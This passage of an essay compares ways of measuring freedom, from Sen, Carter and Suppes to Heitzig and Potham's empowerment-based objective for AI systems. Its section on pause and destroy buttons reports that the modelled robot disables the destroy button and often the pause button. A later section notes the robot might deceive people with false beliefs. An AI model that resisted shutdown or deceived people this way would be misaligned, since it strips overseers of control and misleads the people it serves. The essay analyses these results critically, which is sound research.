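In *Welfare, Preference and Freedom* (1991), Sen objected that counting gives absurd results when options differ in quality. If we only counted options, someone choosing among three things she regards as bad, awful and gruesome would have as much freedom as someone choosing among three she regards as good, terrific and wonderful. Sen concluded that we cannot judge how much freedom a set of options offers without considering what people prefer and have reason to prefer.

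Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom implies that a commuter who can get home only by train and one who can get home only by walking ten miles are equally free. Neither has a choice, but it doesn't follow that they have equal freedom. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, the political philosopher Ian Carter (2021) complains that the axioms conflate freedom, choice and freedom of choice. The first axiom is much easier to accept as a claim about choice than as a claim about freedom.

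Pattanaik and Xu raised the other objection, which concerns similar options, in the same paper. A traveller who can take a blue car or a train seems to have more freedom of choice than one who can take a blue car or a red car, but counting gives each of them two options. Independence causes the problem, because a red car adds little to a blue car but a good deal to a train. The case has the same structure as the box with the third button. Whether empowerment handles it correctly depends on the model. If the states record only whether someone travels by road or rail, the blue and red cars together give 0 bits, but if they also record colour, both pairs give 1 bit.

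### Bringing in what people want

The simplest way to deal with terrible options is to rank each set by its best member. Three gruesome options then rank below three wonderful ones. But under this rule, Jill again gains nothing from any occupation except her favourite. Another rule could rank a set higher only if it has both more options and a better best option, but this would leave many pairs unranked. A single score could combine the number of options with the quality of the best one, but this requires deciding how many extra options make up for a worse favourite.

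Sen's suggestion that preferences should supplement freedom of choice also has a consistency problem. According to *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, the combined ranking is transitive only if the person's preferences agree with the freedom ranking wherever that ranking applies. If they do agree, it is hard to see what independent weight freedom has.

The economist David Kreps had found a different reason to value unchosen options in *A Representation Theorem for Preference for Flexibility* (1979). He considered someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later, without yet knowing what she will want. In its usual form, his rule gives a menu *A* the value

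*V*(*A*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) maxₓ∈ₐ *u*ₛ(*x*)

Here *s* stands for the tastes she may turn out to have, *p*(*s*) for the probability of each, and *u*ₛ(*x*) for the value she would then place on option *x*. Suppose Jill thinks there is a 60% chance that she will prefer engineering and a 40% chance that she will prefer teaching, and that her preferred job will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. Engineering alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4, or 7.6. Both jobs together are worth 10, because she can wait and take whichever she prefers. A third job worth 2 to her in either case adds nothing.

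Kreps's rule deals with both objections. Three gruesome options have a low value because none is worth much under any tastes, and a red car adds little to a blue one unless Jill may come to care strongly about colour. Applying the rule requires knowing which tastes Jill may develop, how likely each is, and how much she would value every option under each of them. The rule also makes the value of an option depend on the chance that she will want it. If her upbringing ensures that she will never want to be an engineer, closing the profession to her does not reduce the value of her options, which is the problem of adaptive preferences again.

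We can also rank sets of options without the probabilities. *Notes on Effective Freedom* ranks one set above another when, under every preference ordering the person might have, it contains an option that beats everything in the other set. The result depends on how many orderings we allow. Foster shows that with a single ordering, only the best option matters. If we allow every logically possible ordering, one set ranks at least as high as another only when it contains all of the other's options, so we can settle only easy comparisons like the one between Jill and her brother.

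If we allow every preference ordering and treat them all as equally likely, we end up counting options again, a result Foster connects with an approach by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose there are 20 jobs in the world and we have no idea which one a person would like best. Any set of five then has a 5/20 chance of containing her favourite, whichever five they are. So anyone who counts options ranks sets of options as if people were no more likely to want a good job than a dreadful one. This may be a sensible assumption about creatures we know nothing about, but we know a fair amount about what people want.

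In *Evaluating Choice* (1982), Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed that an option adds significantly to a person's choice only if someone with reasonable preferences might choose it. Pattanaik and Xu adopted a similar idea in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998). One of their rules counts an option only if at least one reasonable preference ordering would rank it best in the set. Applying such a rule doesn't require knowing what the person herself wants, so it avoids the problem of adaptive preferences. A woman brought up never to consider engineering still loses something when the profession closes to women, since other reasonable people would choose it.

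This way of counting still has two awkward results. First, a set with one gruesome option scores 1, because the only option in a set is also the best one, so Sen's objection still applies in part. Second, an improvement can lower the score. Suppose a village offers work as a nurse, a teacher or a farmer, and reasonable people differ about which is best. The score is 3. If a fourth job becomes available that every reasonable person would prefer to the others, the score falls to 1, although nobody has lost anything. We could avoid both results by counting the options that some reasonable person would choose from all the jobs in the world, but then a decent job that is nobody's first choice would add nothing to the score. Every version also requires someone to decide which preferences are reasonable, which is a value judgement, though a much less demanding one than ranking everybody's options.

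### Counting differences instead of options

Measures of diversity account for near-duplicates directly. In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe give a weight to each attribute that an option may have. The diversity of a set is the total weight of the attributes found in it, with each attribute counted once however many options share it. Suppose being a car and being a train each have a weight of 4, and being blue, red or green each have a weight of 1. A blue car, a red car and a green train then score 5 each on their own. The two cars together score 6, because "car" counts only once, while the blue car and the green train together score 10.

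These scores depend on someone's list of attributes and weights. The philosopher Lawrence Crocker observed that a person who can be a baseball pitcher or a poet is freer than one who can be a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. Most people agree, but Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, points out that this is because they sort careers by what the work is like. If they sorted careers by the first letter of the name, the pitcher and the poet would be the less diverse pair. Similarity always depends on how things are classified, and in human affairs people classify them according to their interests.

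Garnett does not think this makes judgements of diversity as contentious as judgements of worth. Two people may agree that a choice between two packets of the same contraceptive is narrower than a choice between contraception and abortion, but disagree about which choice is more valuable. That seems right, and it explains why diversity appeals to people who want to avoid moral controversy. But it also means that diversity does not help with Sen's objection. Hanging, drowning and poisoning are quite different, so a condemned man allowed to choose among them would have a diverse opportunity set. Changing the weights to favour attributes of good lives would make them measure worth as well as difference.

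### Freedom in bits

The philosopher Patrick Suppes came closest to anticipating a measure of freedom in bits. *The Application of Entropy to the Measurement of Social and Economic Freedom* (1979) had already borrowed entropy from communication theory, on the ground that people often call unpredictability liberty. In 1987, Suppes ranked sets of acts by freedom using axioms like those that underlie the measurement of length. Critics replied that adding options means little if they offer no genuine diversity. In *The nature and measurement of freedom* (1996), Suppes measured freedom as the entropy of people's actual choices, using the proportion of people who choose an option as its probability.

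Suppes calculated this entropy for American presidential elections. Based on the popular vote, the freest elections, with 1.87 bits each, were those of 1860, when Abraham Lincoln had three substantial opponents, and 1912. The least free, with 0.98 bits, was that of 1964, when Lyndon Johnson defeated Barry Goldwater.

If every choice leads with certainty to its own distinct outcome, Suppes's measure, the entropy of the choices, equals effective empowerment. Maximizing this entropy over all patterns of choice would give empowerment, and so the same ranking as counting options, but Suppes did not do this. He thought that unpredictability was the surest sign of autonomy in economic and political choices, and he preferred to judge institutions by results.

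As a result, the measure falls when people agree. An honest election won by 90% to 10% scores only 0.47 bits, and a unanimous one scores zero. Suppes partly accepted the objection that freedom lies in the conditions of an election, such as open debate and serious rival candidates, but replied that they are hard to measure and that a free process would seldom produce an unfree result. That may be a reasonable guess about national politics, where citizens usually disagree, but it is a poor guide to individuals. For example, a vegetarian who orders the only meatless dish every week scores zero, however long the menu is.

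Suppes also dealt with near-duplicates. At a conference in 1994, the economist Ken Binmore asked him about an election between two politically identical candidates. Suppes proposed listing the properties that matter to voters and calculating the entropy over types of candidate. With *m* properties that a candidate either has or lacks, there are 2ᵐ possible types. Two identical candidates belong to one type, so the entropy is zero. He then added weights, because a candidate's views on foreign policy matter more to most voters than views on the budget for national parks. The formula itself was still value-free, but applying it now required a judgement about which differences matter and how much.

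Suppes also did not think that more freedom was always better. When the British House of Commons voted on the corn laws in 1843, the Liberals were divided, but all the Conservatives who voted were on the same side. By 1846 many Conservatives had changed sides, and the entropy of the vote had risen from 0.81 to 0.98 bits. Suppes remarked that not everyone would welcome such a change. An election in which a vast number of candidates each got the same number of votes would have very high entropy, but it might leave a country impossible to govern.

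### Carter's case for neutrality

All these repairs assume that a good measure of freedom should agree with our sense of which options matter. Carter (1999) rejects that assumption in *A Measure of Freedom*. He distinguishes a freedom's specific value, which comes from what one is free to do, from its non-specific value, which does not depend on the particular options. Similarly, money is valuable only for what it can buy, yet people sensibly want more of it before they have decided what to buy.

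*Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021) sets out four arguments by Carter that freedom has non-specific value. First, a prisoner released without warning may be overjoyed before thinking of anything specific to do. Second, people's aims change, so someone who does not know what she will want in ten years has a reason to keep many options open, just as a society has a reason to allow experiments whose results nobody can foresee. Third, governments often cannot tell which options are meaningful to which citizens, and liberals think governments should not try to impose an answer. Fourth, people live autonomous lives partly by turning things down, taking risks, making sacrifices and admitting mistakes. They can do this in pursuit of almost any aim, so autonomy requires freedom in general.

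If freedom is valuable in this way, it makes sense to ask how much of it a person has, and Carter argues that the answer must not depend on how good her options are. A measure that weights options by their worth rises when the options improve. If the weights represent contributions to welfare, the total measures the welfare the options make possible, and calling it "freedom" adds nothing. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka concluded from a similar argument that talk of overall freedom is redundant, since everything worth saying is about the value of particular freedoms. Carter agrees that this follows for measures based on value, but thinks they were wrong to consider no other kind.

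If a government closes ten mediocre careers and opens one excellent one, and the weighted total goes up, the citizens count as freer on a weighted measure. Someone who accepts that the new career is better but objects to losing the other ten cannot express the objection in terms of freedom. Carter wants freedom to be an independent standard, so that people can argue for a policy because it increases freedom, or against an otherwise beneficial one because it reduces freedom. Weights also make it harder to compare people's freedom. If two citizens disagree about which options are good, they may have no agreed weights for deciding which of them is freer. Carter raised this problem in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*.

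Carter measures freedom by how much physical change, across space and time, a person's available movements could foreseeably bring about, taking care not to count overlapping changes twice. He does not simply count a list of actions, because the same arm movement can be described as extending an arm through a car window or as signalling a turn, and the list would grow with every new description. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another cannot, the first has more freedom in that respect. Carter hoped that this measure would also deal with near-duplicate options. Twenty-one brands of washing powder need not give three times as much freedom as seven, because the first brand already lets the shopper wash her clothes, and another brand adds little more than the ability to take a different box off the shelf.

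### Replies to Carter

Sugden denies that physics provides a neutral point of view. An artist or a biologist would distinguish changes in the world differently from a physicist, and he sees no reason to prefer a measure based on how far objects move. He concludes that people have reason to want opportunity as a space for individuality, but nobody can measure it, because every measure favours some ways of living over others.

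Carter replies by distinguishing value-free measures, whose definitions contain no ethical terms, from value-independent ones, which can be justified without any appeal to ethics. He claims only that his measure is value-free, and he accepts that there may be ethical reasons for choosing it. This distinction keeps his position consistent. It applies equally to empowerment, whose formula contains no term for value even though a modeller must decide which states to distinguish. But neutrality loses much of its appeal if people choose a measure for ethical reasons, because anyone who rejects those reasons has no cause to accept the results.

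Garnett argues that Carter's own reasons for valuing freedom favour variety over quantity. If someone might be wrong that a blue car is the best way to travel, having the option of a train protects them against that mistake better than having the option of a red car. A state that allowed only heterosexual marriage but offered a choice of fonts for the licence would give couples many options but hardly any room to live differently. Carter's physical measure does not always track variety either. A list of fifty different wines is more varied than a list of fifty merlots, but drinking a wine from either list has much the same physical effects.

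Matthew Kramer, another philosopher of freedom, objects to leaving worth out altogether. He accepts that people make mistakes about which freedoms matter, but points out that they are also very often right, so he thinks worth should be judged cautiously rather than ignored. His measure multiplies the physical extent of freedom by factors for the value of particular freedoms. Carter replies that these factors still depend on what a person is free to do, so the result mixes the amount of freedom with its specific value.

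Carter's claim that weighted measures collapse into something else is partly right. Ranking a set by its best option measures the welfare it makes available, and Kreps's rule measures the welfare a person can expect. A weighted count is different because it includes options the person does not take. Foster raises the possibility of dropping the first axiom and giving each option its own weight, so that a set's score is the sum of its options' weights. If engineering has a weight of 10 and teaching 8, Jill scores 18 with both and 10 with engineering alone, although she becomes an engineer in either case. A measure of her achieved welfare would give the same score both times. The weighted count is still open to the charge of redundancy, however, because 18 is only the sum of the values of two particular freedoms.

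Cote distinguishes the amount of freedom from its value. He holds that three gruesome options may offer as much freedom as three wonderful ones, but that this freedom is less valuable. This removes the contradiction between Sen's example and a neutral measure, though it also means that the neutral measure can't be used to decide which set to provide. Carter would not object to that, since he agrees that both the extent of freedom and the value of particular options matter. He also accepts that measures based on value can be useful, but complains that they hide the extent of freedom or mix it with something else.

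Garnett proposes measuring freedom by the specific value of the options, their variety and their number. He includes number because any judgement of variety relies on someone's way of dividing up the world, which may be wrong. In some cases he would give number little weight, since hardly anyone would care whether a fridge held fifty identical cans of Coke or five hundred. He thinks each part's weight should depend on the strength of the reasons for neutrality, including the risk of error and respect for people who reasonably disagree. Philosophers would have to argue about those reasons directly, because no formula for combining the three parts could settle them.

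## Can a measure of human power follow people's goals without ranking them?

An AI system that acts for people needs a definite score for each situation it might bring about, so it cannot leave open how to weigh worth, variety and number. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose such a score in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They cite Sen's capability approach as their inspiration and object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of people's ability to attain goals. Their score depends on how many goals a person could attain and how reliably, but not on which of those goals are worth attaining. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version with the same core.

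Heitzig and Potham's AI system, which they call the robot, has a model of the world, with states, actions and the probability of each next state. It also has a model of human behaviour, which predicts what a person would do in each state if she were pursuing a given goal. It has no beliefs about which goals she is actually pursuing, and an objective that doesn't depend on such beliefs is called goal-agnostic. Heitzig and Potham avoid these beliefs because people's goals change and nobody can reliably work them out from behaviour.

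### From a goal to a probability

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states. For example, "be at the clinic" is the set of states in which the person is at the clinic, whatever the weather or the time of day. The robot computes her power over a set of possible goals, called the goal family. Every state must belong to at least one goal in the family.

The goal-attainment capability *C*(*s*, *g*) is roughly the probability that a person who starts in state *s* and pursues goal *g* will reach it, reduced for delay. The robot calculates it by a rule with three cases:

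- If *s* belongs to *g*, then *C*(*s*, *g*) = 1.
- If *s* is an end state outside *g*, then *C*(*s*, *g*) = 0.
- Otherwise, *C*(*s*, *g*) = γ × the average of *C*(*s*′, *g*) over the possible next states *s*′, weighted by their probabilities.

The number γ, which lies between 0 and 1, gives less weight to goals that take longer to reach, since a goal may no longer matter by the time a person reaches it.

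Suppose a woman has to walk to a bus stop and take a bus to a clinic, and γ is 0.9. The bus comes four times in five, and if it doesn't come, she doesn't get to the clinic that day. At the bus stop, her goal-attainment capability is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. At home, one step earlier, it is 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65. If the robot's model predicts that she will get lost on the way to the bus stop one time in ten, the figure at home falls to about 0.58. Her predicted mistakes therefore lower the score, as an unreliable bus does.

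Heitzig and Potham derive part of this rule from axioms. Among other things, they require the score to depend only on how likely each course of events is, to be zero only for a goal the person has no chance of reaching, and to rise whenever the prospects at the next step improve. Many formulas meet these conditions, because one could transform the probabilities before and after averaging them. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one for pragmatic reasons.

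### From probabilities to bits

Individual power combines the goal-attainment capabilities for all the goals in the family:

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal *g*, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. A person who can choose with certainty and without delay among *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of individual power, so in this simple case the measure ranks people by counting, as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does.

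The resemblance comes from the axioms. Neutrality requires that individual power depend only on how many goals have each level of goal-attainment capability, not on which goals they are. If a person can reach a hospital with probability 0.9 and a casino with probability 0.2, swapping the two probabilities leaves her score unchanged. This extends Pattanaik and Xu's axiom that all sets with one option offer the same freedom. Under an independence axiom, also like theirs, a goal that is equally attainable in two situations cannot affect which situation ranks higher. If we also require that unreachable goals add nothing and that the score rise with each goal-attainment capability, the robot must transform each capability in the same way and add up the results.

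The exponent comes from the axiom of reliability preference, under which moving some goal-attainment capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all. Without an exponent, both have a sum of 2 (2 × 1 and 4 × ½). With ζ = 2, the person facing coin tosses has a sum of 4 × ¼ = 1, so she has 0 bits of power and the other person has 1. A further axiom, that delaying all goals equally must not change a ranking, then rules out every transformation except raising to a power.

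The measure is logarithmic because it must be additive. If two parts of someone's life do not affect each other, and each of her goals combines a goal from each part, her power must be the sum of her power in the two parts. Someone with four possible jobs and eight possible flats has 32 combinations, or 5 bits, with 2 bits from the jobs and 3 from the flats.

None of this determines the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly for reasons of symmetry, though symmetry is not evidence about how much people mind uncertainty. Suppose a situation has *k* possible outcomes, each of them a separate goal. Someone who controls the outcome has log₂ *k* bits, and someone whose outcome is fixed in advance has 0. If chance alone decides, with equal probabilities, the score is −log₂ *k* when ζ is 2, as far below zero as full control is above it. A gambler at a roulette wheel with 37 numbers has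 −5.2 bits on this measure, while his empowerment is zero. Negative scores occur only in simplified examples like this one, where the starting state satisfies no goal.

### How individual power relates to empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as great as empowerment when one person makes a single choice, each possible outcome is a separate goal, ζ is 1, and the person always takes the action most likely to attain her goal. For example, if the box with two buttons and two lamps lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, empowerment is 0.53 bits and individual power is log₂ (0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits.

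For larger values of ζ, individual power is at least as large as a reduced form of empowerment, which subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. With ζ = 2, the faulty box has 0.70 bits of individual power and 0.06 bits of this reduced empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since proved bounds that also cover longer sequences of actions.

The inequality can fail when people make mistakes. If the woman is so confused that she presses a button at random whichever lamp she wants, she gets the right lamp half the time, so her individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. Her empowerment is still 0.53 bits because it doesn't account for her mistakes.

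### When more options reduce power

Allowing for mistakes changes how many options a robot should offer. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who faces a menu of *k* options, each leading to a different goal, and chooses the one she wants with probability

*e*^β / (*e*^β + *k* − 1)

The number β measures how accurately she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows her mistakes disappear. Each extra option adds a goal, but it also adds a chance of choosing wrongly and so makes all the other goals less attainable. Individual power is greatest when *k* is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options:

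| Options | Chance of getting the one she wants | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding options for as long as it could, whereas Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop at about 19 options. That seems a clear improvement for people who find it hard to choose among many options.

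Nineteen options is still a strange recommendation, because the person would get what she wants only 53% of the time. Going from ten options to nineteen adds 0.15 bits to her power but cuts her success rate by 16 percentage points. Unless β is small, the chance of success at the best menu size is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ. With ζ = 2, that is about a half even for people who choose very accurately, because their best menus are longer. Raising ζ to 3 would shorten the menu in the example to nine or ten options and raise the success rate to about 70%.

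The recommended number of options also does not depend on what the options are. The formula gives the same answer for nineteen soups as for nineteen medicines, although getting the wrong soup is a small disappointment and getting the wrong medicine could be a disaster. Someone designing a pharmacy's website would surely offer fewer options than someone designing a café's.

People's mistakes also give the robot a reason to check its orders. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person who wants either A or B has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer each time the robot asks, so a robot that obeys at once acts wrongly 10% of the time. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again whenever the two answers differ, it acts wrongly only when she makes the same mistake twice in a row, which happens in 1% of rounds. With γ = 0.99, one confirmation raises her goal-attainment capability for each goal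 from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because it adds delay and more chances to make a mistake. The robot should therefore ask for confirmation once, though Heitzig and Potham had given the number as two in 2025. By their account, a robot maximising empowerment has no reason to ask.

In this model, the number of confirmations depends on the error rate and the penalty for delay, but not on how bad a mistake would be. A robot that also took a person's future options into account would be more careful with an order that could remove many of them, such as one to empty her savings account. It would have no such reason to take extra care with an order to delete the only recording of her late father's voice, because the deletion would hardly affect what she could do afterwards.

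The robot also has an incentive to make binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons and then acting as labelled. People who know how the robot will respond can plan better, so they can achieve more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that, if a person is perfectly rational and their goals don't concern the commitment itself, the robot never loses by committing in advance to the behaviour it would have chosen anyway, and usually gains.

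### Adding up the power of many people

A robot that affects several people needs a way to combine their scores. Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

where the sum runs over people and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. Someone with very little power contributes a large term to the sum and so lowers *P* a great deal, while an extremely powerful person contributes almost nothing. The formula follows from axioms much like those for individual power. It treats people alike, and moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raises *P*.

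The aversion to inequality is strongest when someone is about to lose the last of their power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so no increase in the other's power can make up for the loss. In general, the loss of one person's last bit outweighs any gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who have 1 bit each.

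With ξ = 1, this protects a person's last bit against gains to only one other person. If the person lost that bit while two others each went from 1 bit to 3, the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.25, which counts as an improvement under the robot's objective. To protect the last bit against any gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. The aversion is much milder among people with plenty of options. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham calculated that, with ξ = 1, taking one option from a person who has many can be offset by giving five more to someone with twice as many.

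Oddly, adding a person with finite power lowers *P*, because each such person adds a positive term to the sum. Two people with 2 bits each give *P* = 1, and adding a third with the same power reduces it to 0.42, although neither of the first two has lost any power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach is likely to raise problems of population ethics, as welfare theories do.

The full objective combines *P* over time and over uncertain futures, again giving extra weight to the worst cases. The robot takes higher-scoring actions more often but does not always take the highest-scoring one, because its models may be wrong and the formulas probably miss something important about power.

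### Pausing and destroying the robot

Concern for future power has a less welcome consequence when people want to switch the robot off. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that raises one person's power from *x* bits to *y* by helping her. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button gives her one more bit, because she can press it or leave it alone, but she loses the robot's help while it is paused, or for ever if she destroys it.

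For most parameter values in the model, the robot lets the human pause it but disables the destroy button. It would leave the destroy button enabled only if it estimated that she was very unlikely to press it. If it expects her to pause it too often, or if its help greatly increases her power, it disables the pause button as well. In one example where the robot raises her power from 90 bits to 100, it allows pausing only if the chance that she will pause it at any step is below about one in eleven.

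The robot should be less tolerant of a pause button than this example suggests. The proof scores a state in which the person has *y* bits as a power of *y*, such as −1/*y*, but the objective defined earlier in the paper scores it as −2^(−*y*) when the parameters for inequality between people and over time are both 1. With that formula, a robot that adds *d* bits allows the pause button only if the chance of its use is below about 1/(2^*d* − 1). This limit falls as the robot adds more bits, from one in seven for 3 bits to about one in a thousand for 10.

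Neutrality between goals contributes to this result. The pause button is worth one bit because the robot treats pausing and not pausing as two more possible goals, like wearing a red or a blue shirt. Many people would say that being able to stop a powerful machine matters far more than choosing a shirt, and anyone who agrees has a reason to give the goal of pausing more weight.

### How much of Sen's idea the measure captures

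Conversion factors fit into the measure easily, since a good model would reflect all of them in the probability that a person reaches her goal. Bicycles and incomes enter the formula only through what they help people attain, as Sen thought they should. If custom keeps women from riding, the model of other people's behaviour should include those who would stop them.

The measure also handles one form of adaptive preferences well. If a woman's upbringing has taught her never to want a career, the measure still scores her ability to have one, because the robot calculates what would happen if she pursued it. But few women in her position may have tried, so the behaviour model would have little evidence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that their results apply to actual people only as far as the model of them is accurate. An error could easily favour the robot, because a model that exaggerates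 what people can do makes them look powerful without any help.

Reliability matters in the capability approach too. In *Disability Among Equals*, the political philosopher Jonathan Wolff (2004) argues that people need "genuine opportunities for secure functionings", and he uses two of Sen's examples to support this. On the edge of the Sundarban forest in Bangladesh and India, very poor people live by collecting wild honey, and tigers kill about fifty or more of them every year. Kader Mia, a Muslim labourer whom Sen encountered as a child in Dhaka, went to work in a Hindu neighbourhood during a time of violence because his family needed food, and was stabbed to death. Wolff thinks exposure to such risks is a disadvantage even for those who come to no harm.

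A higher value of ζ penalises uncertain attainment, so the measure captures part of this idea. But de-Shalit and Wolff (2013), in *On Fertile Functionings*, also want people to be able to keep a functioning over time and to be free from worry about losing it. In Heitzig and Potham's rule, a goal scores 1 as soon as the person reaches it. If the goal is to have a job, a labourer hired this morning has attained it, even if he is likely to lose the job tomorrow. The robot would account for any later loss of power caused by his unemployment, but not for the loss of this particular goal. One remedy is to use goals that depend on a course of events, such as "stay employed for ten years". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the same rule works for these goals if each state records the history that led to it.

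### Goals that conflict with each other

Scoring goals one at a time creates a further problem. The honey gatherers can feed their families by going into the forest and keep safe from tigers by staying out of it, so both goals may look highly attainable, although nobody can be sure of attaining both. Wolff describes this as a risk that arises when securing one functioning endangers another. A review of Wolff and de-Shalit's *Disadvantage* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports their finding that poor people often have to sacrifice some functionings to secure others, such as not being hungry.

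Sen's capability sets avoid the problem because they contain whole combinations of functionings. The single parent can either hold a job or care for her children, while the mother with a good nursery next door can do both. If the goal family contains only "hold a job" and "care for the children", each woman can attain either goal, so each has 1 bit. Adding the goal of doing both leaves the single parent at 1 bit but raises the other mother to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

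Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow a goal family to include such joint goals but do not require it. The additivity axiom relies on joint goals, but only for parts of life that do not affect each other. Including every combination soon takes a lot of computation, because ten functionings that a person either achieves or lacks give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.

Even a complete list of combinations would not reproduce Sen's judgement about the two women. If we again write the job first and the care second, the first woman can attain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where (0, 0) means having no job and neglecting her children. The second woman can also attain (1, 1), so she has 2 bits to the first woman's 1.58. But if the second woman lost (0, 0), she too would have 1.58 bits. On a neutral measure, gaining a nursery, which adds (1, 1), is therefore worth the same as gaining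 the option of (0, 0).

### What neutrality rules out

Reliability preference and neutrality can together produce a ranking that almost everyone would reject. Suppose a man's brother is dying in another town, and the two possible goals are to arrive in time and to arrive too late. If a strike has closed the railway, he is certain to be too late, and the sum in the formula is 0² + 1² = 1. If the trains are running but are so unreliable that he has an even chance of arriving in time whatever he does, the sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The measure ranks the closed railway higher because the closure makes one of the two goals certain. Arriving too late counts as a goal because Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some goal, however little anyone would want it.

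Counting people's future power corrects some rankings of this kind. A robot that counts it would not prefer a patient's certain death to a 50% chance of recovery, because a dead patient can achieve no further goals. Good health, education and freedom of movement help with so many goals that a neutral measure will usually favour them, and they cover a good part of Nussbaum's list. The correction fails for things people value for their own sake, such as being with a dying brother, which does not give a man more options afterwards.

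Heitzig and Potham adopt neutrality because they want the robot to rely on what it can infer from the structure of its world model, and because they doubt that anyone can easily compile a list of fundamental capabilities, not because they think all goals are equally good. They also suggest that a robot could weight the sum by its beliefs about people's actual goals, which would reflect what people want rather than what is worth having.

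Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, accepts that lists and weights are hard to settle, but argues that people should discuss valuations openly instead of burying them in "some mechanical formula". He considers it an advantage of his approach that it forces this discussion. Leaving a capability off the list gives it a weight of zero, and measuring advantage by income uses market prices as weights. Equal weights are also a valuation, because they imply that seeing a doctor and choosing a ringtone matter equally if each is one goal in the family.

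How much each part of life counts therefore depends on how finely someone divides the goals. If the family contains one goal of being healthy and twenty of owning a shirt in a particular colour, a person who loses her health but gains two new colours of shirt counts as more powerful. Heitzig and Potham recognise that such differences distort the measure, and that people could manipulate the goal family. They offer an alternative that makes every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. This also makes the calculation easier, but the weights then depend on how someone divided the world into states, as they do with empowerment. They had rejected a similar proposal in their 2025 version, partly because refining the world model would distort the results.

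### Freedom in the process

Sen would also object to judging a robot only by what people can attain. He distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom from the process aspect, and capabilities describe only the first well. In his example, Natasha has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, but they have taken the decision from her. Individual power reflects part of this loss, because she can no longer stay at home, but it does not reflect whether an order or the weather removed that option.

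The omission matters because Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot might deceive people. When everyone would do better by cooperating but each person expects the others not to, the robot could raise everybody's goal-attainment capability by giving them false beliefs about one another. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising gaps between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts. That would discourage these lies, but it adds a rule about how the robot may treat people that is not part of the measure of power.

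## When do empowerment and valued freedom point in opposite directions?

Empowerment and individual power often rank situations in the same order, since both tend to rise as a person gains control over more outcomes. To find out when the rankings differ, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate the two through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens.

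Suppose an observer knows that the woman with the two-button box wants one of the lamps to light, and thinks she is equally likely to want either. If each button always lights its own lamp, he can tell which lamp she wanted by seeing which one lights, so goal revelation is 1 bit. If the lamps light at random, he learns nothing about her goal. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the path of states over a fixed number of steps. With *N* equally likely goals, it can't exceed log₂ *N*. The probabilities describe the observer's beliefs, and the robot still has no belief about which goal the person has.

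### From attaining goals to having influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment

The floor is a minimum for goal revelation, based on how often the person succeeds. Suppose the observer always guesses that she wanted whatever she got. As long as no course of events satisfies two goals at once, this rule gives him a single guess, and he is right at least as often as she attains her goal. A person who usually succeeds is therefore easy to read. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a success rate into a minimum number of bits. If *N* goals are equally likely and the person attains her goal with average probability *p*, the floor is

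log₂ *N* − H(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(*N* − 1)

where H(*p*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. With four goals and a success rate of 90%, the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or 1.37 bits. If she succeeds no more often than a random guess would, the floor is zero.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate *p* from individual power *I*, as 2^*I* / *N*. This understates her success rate when the exponent ζ is above 1 or when the formula penalises delay. The floor still holds in those cases, but it may be lower than necessary. Individual power is not part of the chain and can exceed empowerment, as it does for the box that lights the wrong lamp one time in ten. With ζ = 1, all four quantities in the chain are 0.53 bits for that box. With ζ = 2, the floor drops to 0.30 bits and the other three do not change.

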